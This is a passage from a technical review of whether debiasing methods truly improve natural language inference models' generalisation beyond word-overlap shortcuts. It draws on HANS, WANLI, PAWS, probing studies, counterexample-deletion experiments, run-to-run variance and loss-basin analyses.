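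The sceptical view is therefore well supported for product of experts on HANS, since there is no sign of improved ability under either assumption. The averages are not enough to decide whether the view also holds for the forgettable-examples method. Researchers could find out by taking the probability that each model assigns to *entailment* on every pair and comparing the models' accuracy on both halves at every possible threshold.

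### The reverse bias

If debiasing taught a model to judge inference better, the improvement should also appear on pairs with little word overlap. Rajaee and colleagues tested this by combining all of SNLI into one test set, sorting its pairs by overlap and evaluating models fine-tuned on MNLI. The table gives the standard models' accuracy on entailment and non-entailment pairs, in that order.

| Word overlap | BERT | RoBERTa |
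|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 / 13.3% | 99.7 / 17.6% |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9 / 83.0% | 95.9 / 92.7% |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 85.2 / 86.2% | 91.5 / 84.5% |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 74.2 / 91.9% | 85.8 / 90.2% |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 64.5 / 95.1% | 78.5 / 93.8% |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5 / 96.7% | 68.6 / 96.0% |
| None | 61.6 / 95.2% | 77.2 / 93.6% |

The familiar bias towards *entailment* appears only when word overlap is complete. As overlap falls, the models lean towards *non-entailment*, which Rajaee and colleagues call the *reverse bias*. For example, the premise "A couple sits in the grass" entails the hypothesis "People are outside", although the two sentences share no words. BERT misclassified nearly four in ten of the entailment pairs without overlap.

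The same calculation as before gives BERT a d′ between 2.0 and 2.4 in the six lower bands and 1.6 at complete overlap. Its ability to separate the labels therefore changes much less across the bands than its preference for one label does.

Longer training, forgettable examples and product of experts all improved accuracy on non-entailment pairs with complete overlap, product of experts most of all. They also lowered accuracy on entailment pairs with complete overlap, especially for BERT. At low overlap, all three performed about as well as standard fine-tuning, so the reverse bias remained.

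This is evidence against a general improvement in inference, but it also complicates the simplest sceptical account, that debiasing makes a model less willing to answer *entailment* on all pairs. That should have made the reverse bias noticeably worse, yet accuracy at low overlap stayed much the same. The change in threshold therefore seems to apply mainly to pairs with high overlap. A debiased model may have learned to answer *entailment* less readily when all the words match, rather than learning a better rule or a general preference for *non-entailment*.

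The reverse bias may not be a shortcut in the same sense as the overlap rule. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* describes an experiment with RoBERTa-large in which all the training pairs had more than 80% overlap and the labels were equally common. Overlap did not predict the label in training, yet the model did poorly on pairs with less than 20% overlap, especially entailment pairs. The paper's explanation is that such pairs need different knowledge. For example, recognizing that "He lives in the northern part of Canada" entails "He stays in a cold place" requires knowing that northern Canada is cold. Some of the errors at low overlap may therefore come from missing knowledge, which changing the threshold or the loss would not supply.

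### Probing debiased models

The probes in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* usually detected word overlap more easily in debiased models than in standard ones. This also supports the sceptical view, because it counts against the common assumption that a model that does better on HANS has learned more robust features.

The researchers balanced the data so that half the pairs had complete overlap. They measured how easily a probe learned to recognise these pairs by its *compression*,

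C = L₁ / L₂,

where L₂ is the minimum description length that Lovering and colleagues also used, and L₁ is the number of bits needed when guessing with equal probabilities. A compression of 1 means that the probe is no help, and a compression of 4 means that it needs a quarter as many bits as guessing.

Compression was 1.4 with random weights, 1.9 after pre-training and 3.2 after standard fine-tuning on MNLI. For the eight debiased models, it ranged from 3.6 to 4.9. The researchers also varied the strength of one method, a form of reweighting that raises each pair's usual weight to a power γ. A larger γ discounted easy pairs more and made overlap easier for the probe to detect.

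Debiasing usually makes a shortcut easier to detect, but there are exceptions. On SNLI, compression fell from 4.6 for the standard model to 4.2 under confidence regularisation and 4.1 under one version of reweighting, although both methods improved accuracy on HANS−. How easy a shortcut is to detect also doesn't reliably predict how well the model will do. Across the eight debiased models trained on MNLI, the correlation between compression for overlap and improvement on HANS− was only 0.36. For negation words in MNLI, the corresponding correlation across seven models was −0.26.

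The researchers also probed for nine linguistic properties, such as the tense of the main verb and whether its subject is singular. Compression for tense was 3.05 in the pre-trained model, 2.38 after standard fine-tuning and 2.52 on average after debiasing. Most other differences between the standard and debiased models were also small, and generally within the variation between runs. If debiasing worked by restoring linguistic features from pre-training, one might expect a larger recovery, but a model could also make better use of features that are no easier to extract than before.

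### Features on which the label depends

In reply to the probing result, *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* distinguishes two kinds of feature that researchers call spurious. In film reviews, the name "Spielberg" may occur mostly with praise, but it is *irrelevant* because replacing it would not change whether a review is positive. The word "not" in a hypothesis is different, because removing it often changes the correct label. A model shouldn't answer *contradiction* just because the hypothesis contains "not", but it can't ignore the word either.

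The paper defines the difference using two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would change that example's label to the given one. Both probabilities are low for an irrelevant feature. A feature such as "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency.

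On this account, word overlap is in the same category as "not". "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". If "guard" replaces "doctor" in the hypothesis, overlap falls and the label becomes *neutral*. A synonym would not change the label, but most other replacements would. A model that judges entailment correctly therefore has to represent which words match, and a probe can use that information to detect overlap.

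The researchers tested this on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of a 2. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two numbers were identical, so the 2 was irrelevant. In the other, a 2 reversed the label. When they weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label, the 2 became harder to extract in the first task but stayed easy to extract in the second.

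They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and compared overlap with an artificial, irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks that usually accompanied the label *neutral*. The table gives compression.

| Training | Word overlap | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Reweighting | 3.9 | 48.5 |

The balanced subsample fits the prediction well, since the exclamation marks became much harder to extract while overlap did not. Product of experts fits it less clearly. Reweighting goes against the prediction because it made the irrelevant feature slightly easier to extract.

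Removing overlap from the representation gives more direct evidence. The researchers repeatedly projected out the directions from which a linear classifier could detect a feature. Once they had largely removed overlap, accuracy dropped sharply on non-entailment pairs with high overlap, whereas removing the exclamation marks had no such effect. The overlap rule fails on these pairs, so a model merely misled by overlap should have improved on them.

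The reply makes the probing result a much weaker argument for scepticism, and *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* acknowledges that easier extraction of bias is not necessarily bad.

### Shortcuts in question answering

In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) examined a related doubt about whether debiased models do better on unfamiliar datasets because they rely less on the shortcut. They studied question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a given text.

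For each of seven shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to a word from the question, they divided the test questions into those where the shortcut should help and those where it should not. They measured reliance on the shortcut by the gap in accuracy between the two groups, counting only the part that random sampling was unlikely to explain. They trained BERT-base on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, and tested it on three other datasets.

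Reliance on a shortcut and performance on other datasets often did not improve together. When confidence regularisation targeted the distance between question words and answers, the average score on the other datasets rose by 2.8 points, but reliance on that shortcut also rose, by 1.1 points. When it targeted similarity between the words of the question and the text, the score rose by 1.5 points and reliance by 0.9. The learned mixin reduced reliance most on average, but it lowered scores on the other datasets by an average of 5.3 points.

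One reason may be that the datasets share shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large learned every one of its SQuAD shortcuts from at least one other question-answering dataset too. Models trained on TriviaQA relied on each of the seven shortcuts more than models trained on SQuAD did. A model can therefore do well on a new dataset by using a shortcut that also works there.

Mikula and colleagues' measure has the same weakness as a score on HANS−, because a model can close the gap by getting worse on the easier group. They warn about this and also report accuracy on the harder group. Some gaps also reflect real differences in difficulty, since people too make more errors on questions with long answers. The study shows that a better score need not come from weaker reliance on the targeted shortcut, but it doesn't show that errors moved from one label to another, because this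 task has no fixed labels.

### The gain on WANLI

The best evidence against the sceptical view of product of experts comes from WANLI. In Rajaee and colleagues' tests, the method raised accuracy on WANLI from 56.9% to 71.6% for BERT and from 59.7% to 73.4% for RoBERTa. These gains are much larger than those on HANS, and WANLI's sentences don't come from templates.

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built the *WANLI* dataset from the quarter of MNLI on which a model's confidence varied most during training. They gave GPT-3 groups of similar pairs with the same label and asked it for another of the same kind. They kept the new pairs on which the MNLI-trained model's predictions varied most, and crowdworkers labelled or revised them. Product of experts gives more influence to hard MNLI pairs, so it might well help with new pairs modelled on them. Such a gain would be real, but it might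 come from learning more from hard examples rather than from extrapolation.

A shift between labels could also raise the score, because the labels in WANLI are uneven. Of the 5,000 test pairs, 1,858 are entailment, 2,397 are neutral and 745 are contradiction. If *neutral* and *contradiction* are merged into *non-entailment*, a model that always gave that label would score 62.8%. That is above BERT's score after standard fine-tuning but well below 71.6%, so always giving one answer can't explain the result.

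A better threshold could produce a gain of this size without a better rule. Suppose standard BERT got 95% of the entailment pairs right and 34% of the others, or about 56.9% overall. With the same d′, the best threshold would raise its overall accuracy to about 75%. The 95% is an assumption, since Rajaee and colleagues don't report accuracy by label on WANLI.

Results from the forgettable-examples method make this explanation less likely. The method moved BERT's threshold on HANS more than half as far as product of experts did, but it raised accuracy on WANLI by only 2.1 points, compared with 14.7 for product of experts. If a general shift towards *non-entailment* explained the gains, the forgettable-examples method would probably have gained more. However, most of the evidence for a shift comes from pairs with complete overlap, so the thresholds may have moved differently on WANLI.

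It is also unclear how many labels the scoring used. Rajaee and colleagues say they merge *neutral* and *contradiction*, but their MNLI scores are close to those other researchers report with three labels. On WANLI with three labels, Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored 64.6% after training on MNLI and 75.4% after training on WANLI. If the 71.6% also uses three labels, product of experts brought BERT-base within four points of a much larger model that had trained on 102,885 WANLI pairs. That would be remarkable for a method that lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.2% to 80.0%. If the 71.6% uses two labels and the 56.9% uses three, part of the gain comes from the scoring. Accuracy for each of the three labels, before and after debiasing, would show which explanation is right.

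## Whether the tested patterns were absent from training

Tu et al. and Rajaee et al. both deleted counterexamples from MNLI and then measured accuracy on HANS, but their experiments differ in almost every other way.

| | Tu and colleagues | Rajaee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted pairs | Non-entailment pairs, highest overlap first, up to 6.4% of MNLI (about 25,000) | 782 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap, or 6,350 with at least 80% |
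| Stage of training | All of fine-tuning | Second round only |
| Method | Standard fine-tuning | Forgettable examples |
| Complete-overlap counterexamples the model still saw | None, by their count | All of them, in the first round |
| Comparison | Random deletions of the same size | Deletions of low-overlap entailment pairs |
| Measurement | Overall accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on each half of HANS |

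### Deleting from one stage or from all of them

Rajaee and colleagues deleted examples only from the second-round data, so the first round still used every counterexample in MNLI. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained for three epochs in each round. On that schedule, a model would train on each forgettable counterexample three times instead of six after the deletion.

The experiment therefore doesn't test extrapolation, and its result is compatible with Tu and colleagues' finding. BERT may need counterexamples to learn that complete overlap doesn't guarantee entailment, but it may not need them again during a second round of training that changes how it uses what it learned.

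Earlier exposure doesn't always prevent a model from adopting the overlap shortcut, however. Even after training on MNLI, Llama-2-7B moved towards the shortcut when overlap perfectly predicted the label in its later training data. Overlap doesn't perfectly predict the label in the forgettable set, and deleting 782 of about 66,000 pairs can hardly change that. How well overlap predicts the label in the later data may therefore matter more than whether those data contain complete-overlap counterexamples.

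The deletion does count against the narrower claim that the second round works mainly by repeating these counterexamples. Researchers would have to delete them from the first round too to find out whether the method needs them at all.

### What the 6.4% deletion also changed

Tu and colleagues deleted pairs from all of the fine-tuning data, but they removed much more than one pattern. The roughly 25,000 deleted pairs are nearly a tenth of MNLI's non-entailment pairs.

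The researchers deleted pairs in order of overlap, highest first, so all 727 counterexamples with complete overlap were gone once they had deleted 0.19% of the training set. Apart from variation between runs, any further fall in accuracy must come from losing pairs with partial overlap. These pairs might have taught the model to check who did what to whom, or only kept it from relying too much on high overlap.

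The deletion also makes the shortcut more reliable. Suppose a model knows only that a pair has complete overlap, and a share p of such pairs are entailment pairs. The lowest average loss it can reach on them is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

McCoy and colleagues counted 2,419 such pairs, of which 2,158 support the shortcut, so p is 0.892 and H is about 0.34. The model can lower the loss further only by using some other feature. Without the counterexamples, p is 1 and H is 0, so using features other than overlap can no longer lower the loss on these pairs.

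The larger deletion leaves only entailment pairs above some overlap cut-off, so a rule that answers *entailment* above that cut-off is never wrong on the remaining pairs. Deleting only the 727 pairs would have the same effect, but only at complete overlap. A model trained on the remaining pairs that fails on HANS may be following strong evidence for the wrong rule, which is different from lacking evidence for the right one.

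Researchers could separate these two effects by deleting every pair with complete overlap, whatever its label. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, this would remove only about 2,400 pairs, or 0.6% of MNLI. The model would then have no labelled examples with complete overlap to support either rule. It could still extend the general tendency of entailment pairs to have more overlap, and a test of extrapolation should measure whether it does.

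The random deletions are also an imperfect control because they remove all three labels about equally, while deleting 25,000 non-entailment pairs raises the share of entailment pairs from about 33.3% to 35.6%. This shift is probably too small to explain a fall to chance on HANS, but a control that deleted the same number of low-overlap non-entailment pairs would rule out that explanation.

### How many counterexamples MNLI contains

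McCoy and colleagues found 261 pairs in MNLI that contradict the lexical overlap rule, while Tu and colleagues found 727. Neither group explains the difference, but the kinds of pairs they found suggest a reason. The 261 pairs include 72 in which the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, whereas the 85% of pairs that Tu and colleagues assign to lexical overlap presumably exclude such runs.

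| Kind of counterexample | McCoy and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Words reordered or taken from separate places | 189 | about 618 |
| Unbroken run of the premise's words | 72 | about 109 |
| Total | 261 | 727 |

More than nine-tenths of the gap is in the first row. One possible reason is that the two groups treated repeated words differently. Rajaee and colleagues count the overlap as complete between the premise "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug", although "man" occurs twice in the hypothesis and only once in the premise. If each word in the hypothesis needed its own match, the overlap would be 9/10 and the pair would not count as complete overlap. This choice can't affect unbroken runs, because every word in a run already has its own match.

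Differences in punctuation, capitalization or how words such as "don't" are split could also contribute. McCoy and colleagues published all 261 of their pairs, so anyone could settle the question by repeating Tu and colleagues' count and comparing the two lists. The word matching that Rajaee and colleagues used would give a still higher total.

Even the lower count may overstate how many MNLI pairs could help a model learn the patterns in HANS. A model could fit 133 of those pairs with a rule about negation, which wouldn't help with HANS because none of its thirty subcases works by dropping a negation. That leaves 128 pairs that might help, or about one in 3,000 training examples.

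Some of those 128 resemble HANS subcases and others conflict with them. In one premise, a columnist argued that "liberal education reform has been an unmitigated failure", and the hypothesis states this as a fact. HANS tests the same inference with clauses after "said", so that pattern is present in MNLI in some form. In another premise, Enron executives were "free to exercise their stock options", and the hypothesis says only that they "were free to exercise". Dropping the object changes the meaning here, but in one HANS subcase "The author read the book" does entail "The author read". A model that overgeneralized from the Enron pair would do worse on HANS+.

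A count of complete-overlap pairs can't show which HANS patterns are absent from MNLI. Researchers would need to search MNLI separately for each of the fifteen non-entailment subcases, then check whether models do worse on the subcases that have no match.

### Training splits that leave out counterexamples

Reif and Schwartz's test is cleaner in some respects, because they deleted counterexamples before any fine-tuning, compared the effect with that of random deletions of the same size, and reported results on both halves of HANS. They deleted 82,829 MNLI pairs and kept 309,873. Their deletion was more than three times the size of Tu and colleagues' largest.

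They used three methods to decide which pairs were counterexamples:

- The first tracks how much probability RoBERTa-base gives to the correct label during training, and selects the pairs with the lowest average.
- The second does the same with a model that reads only the hypothesis.
- The third is the clustering method behind their results on HANS.

The table gives accuracy on held-out counterexamples found by the same method. Each cell lists the results of training on all of MNLI, a random subset, and the set without counterexamples, in that order.

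| Method of finding counterexamples | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability during training | 59.9 / 59.5 / 51.7% | 64.4 / 64.7 / 56.6% |
| Low probability from the hypothesis alone | 79.7 / 79.7 / 68.2% | 81.4 / 81.5 / 71.8% |
| Minority label in its cluster | 71.9 / 71.9 / 50.5% | 74.3 / 75.1 / 57.5% |

Deleting pairs at random made almost no difference, so the losses depend on which pairs the researchers removed. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs would hardly have revealed the change, since RoBERTa-large still averaged 88.4% after training on the three reduced sets, compared with 90.4% after training on all of MNLI.

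The clustering results also leave some room for extrapolation. A model that always gave the most common label in a pair's cluster would get every held-out minority pair wrong. RoBERTa-large got half of them right, compared with less than 3% on HANS−, although the reduced training set contained no pairs that the researchers had identified as minorities. It may have used information that the clusters miss, or it may group sentence pairs differently from the smaller model used to create the clusters. The researchers also assigned half of the training pairs and all of the test pairs to clusters by nearest neighbour, so some pairs may be in the wrong cluster.

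Among the held-out minority pairs, accuracy fell on all three labels, from 51.4% to 45.1% on entailment, from 75.5% to 48.9% on neutral and from 77.8% to 57.6% on contradiction. HANS would show only the failure on non-entailment, because all its pairs have complete overlap. Applying the same method to QQP lowered accuracy on the non-paraphrases in the Wikipedia part of PAWS from 17.7% to 4.9%, while a random deletion lowered it to 13.4%.

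These splits are deliberately severe. Reif and Schwartz chose the clustering settings on a set of film reviews by looking for the largest drop in accuracy on minority examples, then used the same settings for MNLI. They say real datasets would probably contain at least some counterexamples to most shortcuts.

More importantly for extrapolation, they removed only the counterexamples that their methods identified. A non-entailment pair with complete overlap would stay in the clustered training set if its label was the most common in its cluster. They don't report how many such pairs remained. The near-total failure on HANS− therefore can't be attributed specifically to the absence of the pattern that HANS tests from the training data.

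### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would compare standard fine-tuning with debiasing, testing each method both with counterexamples in every stage of training and with them removed from every stage. For debiasing, researchers would have to remove the counterexamples before selecting the forgettable examples or training the weak model, because otherwise the counterexamples could still influence the outcome.

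For the forgettable-examples method, researchers should also delete the pairs from each round separately. Results are missing for models whose first round contained no counterexamples, whether or not the second round did.

The four views predict different results when counterexamples are absent from every stage:

| View | Standard fine-tuning | Debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | High on HANS+, very low on HANS− | Little or no improvement |
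| Pre-training | High on both halves, if the model favours the correct rule strongly enough | Little left to improve |
| Hopeful about debiasing | High on HANS+, low on HANS− | HANS− rises and HANS+ stays high |
| Sceptical | High on HANS+, low on HANS− | HANS− rises and HANS+ falls, with no better separation of the two |

Each deletion should have at least two versions, one that removes only the non-entailment pairs with complete overlap and one that removes all pairs with complete overlap. If a model fails after the first but succeeds after the second, it failed because the remaining entailment pairs strengthened the evidence for the shortcut, not because the pattern was missing. A third version that also removes pairs with partial overlap would show how much the model learns from those pairs.

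The experiment also needs far more runs than usual. The main quantity of interest is the gain from debiasing with counterexamples minus the gain without them, which depends on four averages. If accuracy on HANS− has a standard deviation s between runs, and each average covers n runs, the standard error of this quantity is

SE = 2s / √n.

Rajaee and colleagues report a spread of 4.6 points on HANS− for standard BERT and 7.8 for standard RoBERTa. With s = 5 and their three runs, the standard error would be 5.8 points, larger than many of the effects in dispute. Detecting a five-point difference four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, would take about 30 runs in each of the four conditions, or about 80 with s = 8. These models are small by current standards, so that many runs should be feasible.

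### What pre-training data do to the word "absent"

Removing every example of a pattern from MNLI could still leave unlabelled evidence about it in the pre-training text. For example, the sentence "The doctor visited the lawyer, but the lawyer never visited the doctor" shows that one person can visit another without being visited in return. A model that learned from such sentences would be extrapolating beyond its fine-tuning data, but not beyond its training data as a whole.

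If a model passes HANS after the deletion, it did not need labelled counterexamples. It could have passed because it had a general preference for the correct rule or because its pre-training text contained close equivalents of those counterexamples. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to control the pre-training text too, as Warstadt and colleagues partly did by training models on collections of different sizes.

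A model's pre-training data may also include the test itself. BERT came out before HANS, so its pre-training data can't have included the dataset. RoBERTa came out in the same year as HANS, which makes exposure unlikely. Exposure is harder to rule out for newer models, because McCoy and colleagues put HANS on a public website with its labels, along with their list of counterexamples from MNLI.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, looked for signs of such exposure in OPT and OLMo2, two families of openly available language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used two published methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text. Most results were inconclusive, although they suggested the models had not simply memorised HANS or the other test sets. The training data for OLMo2 are public, but searching such a large collection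 was harder than the researchers had expected.

Checks of this kind are hard to interpret for HANS because its sentences are short, repetitive and made from common words. A model may find "The doctor saw the lawyer" predictable whether or not it has read the dataset. After fine-tuning on 128 MNLI examples, the best model that Boglioni and colleagues tested averaged 61.5% on HANS. A model that had memorised the labels could score far higher, so this result is some evidence against memorisation.

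Those small training sets also come close to the condition that the deletion experiments are meant to create. If the 128 examples were a random sample of MNLI, they would have about a four-in-five chance of including none of the 727 counterexamples. The average of 61.5% might then indicate extrapolation, but scores varied by more than seven points across three runs, and Boglioni and colleagues don't report the two halves of HANS separately. Sentence pairs written after a model's pre-training data were collected would give a safer test for recent models. BERT remains useful for the original dispute because researchers know that HANS was not in its pre-training text.

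## Whether a gain on one test carries over to others

Most of the evidence so far consists of scores on HANS, which has only thirty sentence templates. The four views differ on what a better score there implies for other tests. On the hopeful view, debiasing teaches a model a wider rule, so a model that improves on HANS should also improve on PAWS, where swapping two words usually changes the meaning. The coverage view predicts gains only on patterns that the labelled data contain. On the pre-training view, a better pre-trained model should do better on many tests, provided its pre-training favours the correct rule in each case. The sceptical view predicts gains only on tests where giving one label less often would raise the score.

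If HANS scores do not predict behaviour on other tests, even a large gain on HANS is weak evidence that the model has learned a more general rule. The gain also has to be repeatable, because two runs of the same method can differ on HANS by more than most debiasing methods raise the score.

### A hundred runs of the same model

McCoy and colleagues measured this variation with their hundred BERT models, whose accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs varied by only 1.2 points. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of those pairs. But on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as the doctor and lawyer example, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

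| Part of HANS− | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all five subcases | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| – prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| – relative clauses | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| – conjunctions | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| – passives | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
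| Constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

Chance did not affect every pattern. All hundred models failed on passives, and none scored above 24% on the subsequence or constituent parts.

Some variation between runs is only noise from the choice of test examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. A lucky run on an ordinary test set therefore doesn't produce a better model. The small spread on MNLI could well be noise of this kind.

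The spread on HANS is much too large for that. If each model's errors on the 1,000 swapped pairs were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be at most about 1.2 points, but it was 17. Jordan also found that his result does not hold when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, as they do in HANS.

The runs differed in how well they told HANS+ pairs from HANS− pairs, not only in how readily they answered *entailment*, although they had all learned from the same labelled examples. On lexical overlap pairs, every run scored between 93% and 98% on HANS+, so the best run on HANS− had a d′ of at least about 1.6, and the worst had at most about 0.4.

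### What three or five runs can show

Most of the debiasing studies average three to six runs. If scores have a standard deviation s between runs, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of

SE = s √(2/n).

The table applies this to McCoy and colleagues' results. The last two rows are estimates, because the spread of a combined score depends on how strongly its parts are correlated.

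| Score | s | SE with three runs each | SE with five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swaps | 17 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Lexical overlap part of HANS− | 12 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| All of HANS− | about 5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| All of HANS | about 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

As a rule of thumb, a difference should be at least twice its standard error before researchers take it seriously. With three runs of each method, that means a difference of about 28 points on swaps, 20 on lexical overlap, 8 on HANS− and 4 on HANS as a whole. The real thresholds are higher because three runs also give a poor estimate of s.

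By this standard, the main gain that Rajaee and colleagues reported for the forgettable-examples method is unlikely to be chance. BERT improved by 9.9 points on HANS and by 26.6 on HANS−. Deleting the 782 counterexamples lowered BERT's scores on these tests by 2.1 and 5.6 points, which could easily be chance if debiased models vary as much as standard ones.

Debiased models may vary even more. In *UNMASK*, BERT trained with a product of experts scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4% on the lexical overlap part of HANS− in three runs. The average of 54.3% is well above the roughly 40% that BERT reached when simpler methods selected the shortcuts to correct, but the paper tested those methods with only one seed, and one of the three runs in the average scored below 40%.

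### Separate regions of the loss surface

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss has many minima that training is about equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine which one a run ends in. As remedies, they suggested a stronger inductive bias, which could make some minima more likely than others, and training data that represent more linguistic patterns, which could remove minima where the model ignores those patterns.

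Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the loss around the same hundred models. One can picture every possible setting of a network's weights as a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. To find out whether two models lie in the same valley, the researchers blended their weights:

θ_α = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B,

where θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two models and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, for instance, every weight is the average of the two models' weights. The researchers then measured the loss of each blend on held-out MNLI pairs.

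They compared the five models that did best on the lexical overlap part of HANS− with the five that did worst. The loss stayed low between two of the best models and between two of the worst, but it rose to form a barrier between one of the best and one of the worst. The two groups therefore lie in different valleys, or *basins*. The loss that shows this barrier was measured on ordinary MNLI pairs, without HANS.

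The height of a barrier is the largest amount by which the loss of a blend exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' losses:

BH = max over α of [L(θ_α) − α L(θ_A) − (1 − α) L(θ_B)].

This measure can miss a ridge in the middle of the line. Suppose two models each have a loss of 0.5, and the loss between them dips to 0.3, climbs back to 0.5 at the midpoint and dips to 0.3 again. The barrier between the models is 0, even though a ridge of 0.2 separates the dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the *convexity gap*, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, which is 0.2 in this example.

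The models fell into two clusters based on their convexity gaps. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on lexical overlap much better than the sharpness of its minimum (how steeply the loss rises around it). Models fine-tuned on QQP also fell into clusters, which predicted accuracy on PAWS.

Even within HANS, success on one part can carry over poorly to another. Models that did well on the constituent part tended to be in the cluster that did badly on lexical overlap. Juneja and colleagues think that models in the larger cluster use sentence structure, which helps them with swapped words but also lets them learn the constituent shortcut. Models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Cluster membership was a poor predictor of accuracy on the subsequence part.

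Longer training does not always move a model from one basin to the other. When the researchers followed models through fine-tuning on QQP, some shortcut-using models near the boundary drifted towards the better cluster, while those near the centre of their own cluster moved further into it. This could be one reason why Tu and colleagues found a clear benefit from longer fine-tuning and Rajaee and colleagues found almost none.

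In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the same hundred models and joined the lower layers of one to the upper layers of another. The joined models kept nearly all their accuracy on MNLI when the join was in an early layer. When more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first model, joining a good model to a poor one lowered accuracy considerably, while joining two models from the same group barely lowered it. The runs seem to build similar features in their early layers and to differ in what the last layers do with them. This resembles Warstadt and colleagues' distinction between representing a linguistic feature and preferring it.

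There are two reasons to interpret the basins cautiously. First, accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs also differs between the clusters, so a model's basin may partly reflect how well it learned MNLI. Second, the better group is not very good, since Brown and colleagues count a model as relatively successful if it gets up to half of the lexical overlap pairs in HANS− right.

Still, these models ended up with different rules even though they had the same pre-training and the same few counterexamples. With data like MNLI, neither pre-training nor the counterexamples alone seem to determine which rule a model learns.

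### Correlations between test sets

Scores that vary from run to run could still rise and fall together on different tests. To check whether they do, Boglioni and colleagues tested models on several datasets at many points during fine-tuning. A simple correlation between two tests would be misleading because a model still learning the task will usually improve on both, so they removed the part of each score that in-distribution accuracy could explain.

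For each test set d, they fitted a curve f that predicts the model's score from its in-distribution accuracy at the same checkpoint t. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

e_t = s_t − f(a_t),

where s is the score on the test set and a is in-distribution accuracy. The *partial correlation* between two test sets is then the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

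ρ = corr(e¹, e²).

The made-up figures below show how much difference this can make. The predictions come from fitting a straight line to each test set.

| In-distribution accuracy | HANS | Predicted | Residual | PAWS | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51% | 50% | +1 | 46% | 46.5% | −0.5 |
| 70% | 53% | 54% | −1 | 48% | 48.5% | −0.5 |
| 80% | 57% | 58% | −1 | 53% | 50.5% | +2.5 |
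| 90% | 63% | 62% | +1 | 51% | 52.5% | −1.5 |

A gain on HANS does not necessarily carry over to PAWS. Scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.73, but the residuals have a correlation of −0.67, which means that at a given level of in-distribution accuracy, this model tends to do worse on PAWS when it does better on HANS.

Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2 on either MNLI or SNLI. They used at most 128 examples and low-rank adaptation, which adds a small number of weights and trains only those. Each model answered by predicting words rather than through a new output layer. The table gives average accuracy over three runs with 128 examples, at the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

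| Model | MNLI (trained on MNLI) | HANS (MNLI) | PAWS (MNLI) | HANS (trained on SNLI) | PAWS (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 81.6% | 51.7% | 46.3% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 84.7% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 54.9% | 49.5% |
| OPT 13B | 87.3% | 57.0% | 48.5% | 53.4% | 48.6% |
| OPT 30B | 89.0% | 59.3% | 48.6% | 58.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2 7B | 75.1% | 52.7% | 59.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| OLMo2 13B | 61.2% | 51.3% | 54.7% | 57.3% | 54.8% |
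| OLMo2 32B | 87.4% | 61.5% | 66.9% | 66.7% | 69.6% |

After training on MNLI, the largest OPT model scored higher on HANS than the smallest OLMo2 model (59.3% compared with 52.7%). It scored lower on PAWS (48.6% compared with 59.1%), so which model ranks higher depends on the test.

The partial correlations showed no stable pattern. Two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. The correlations were no stronger for larger models, and training on SNLI instead of MNLI made little overall difference. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that claims about generalisation need evidence from several test sets.

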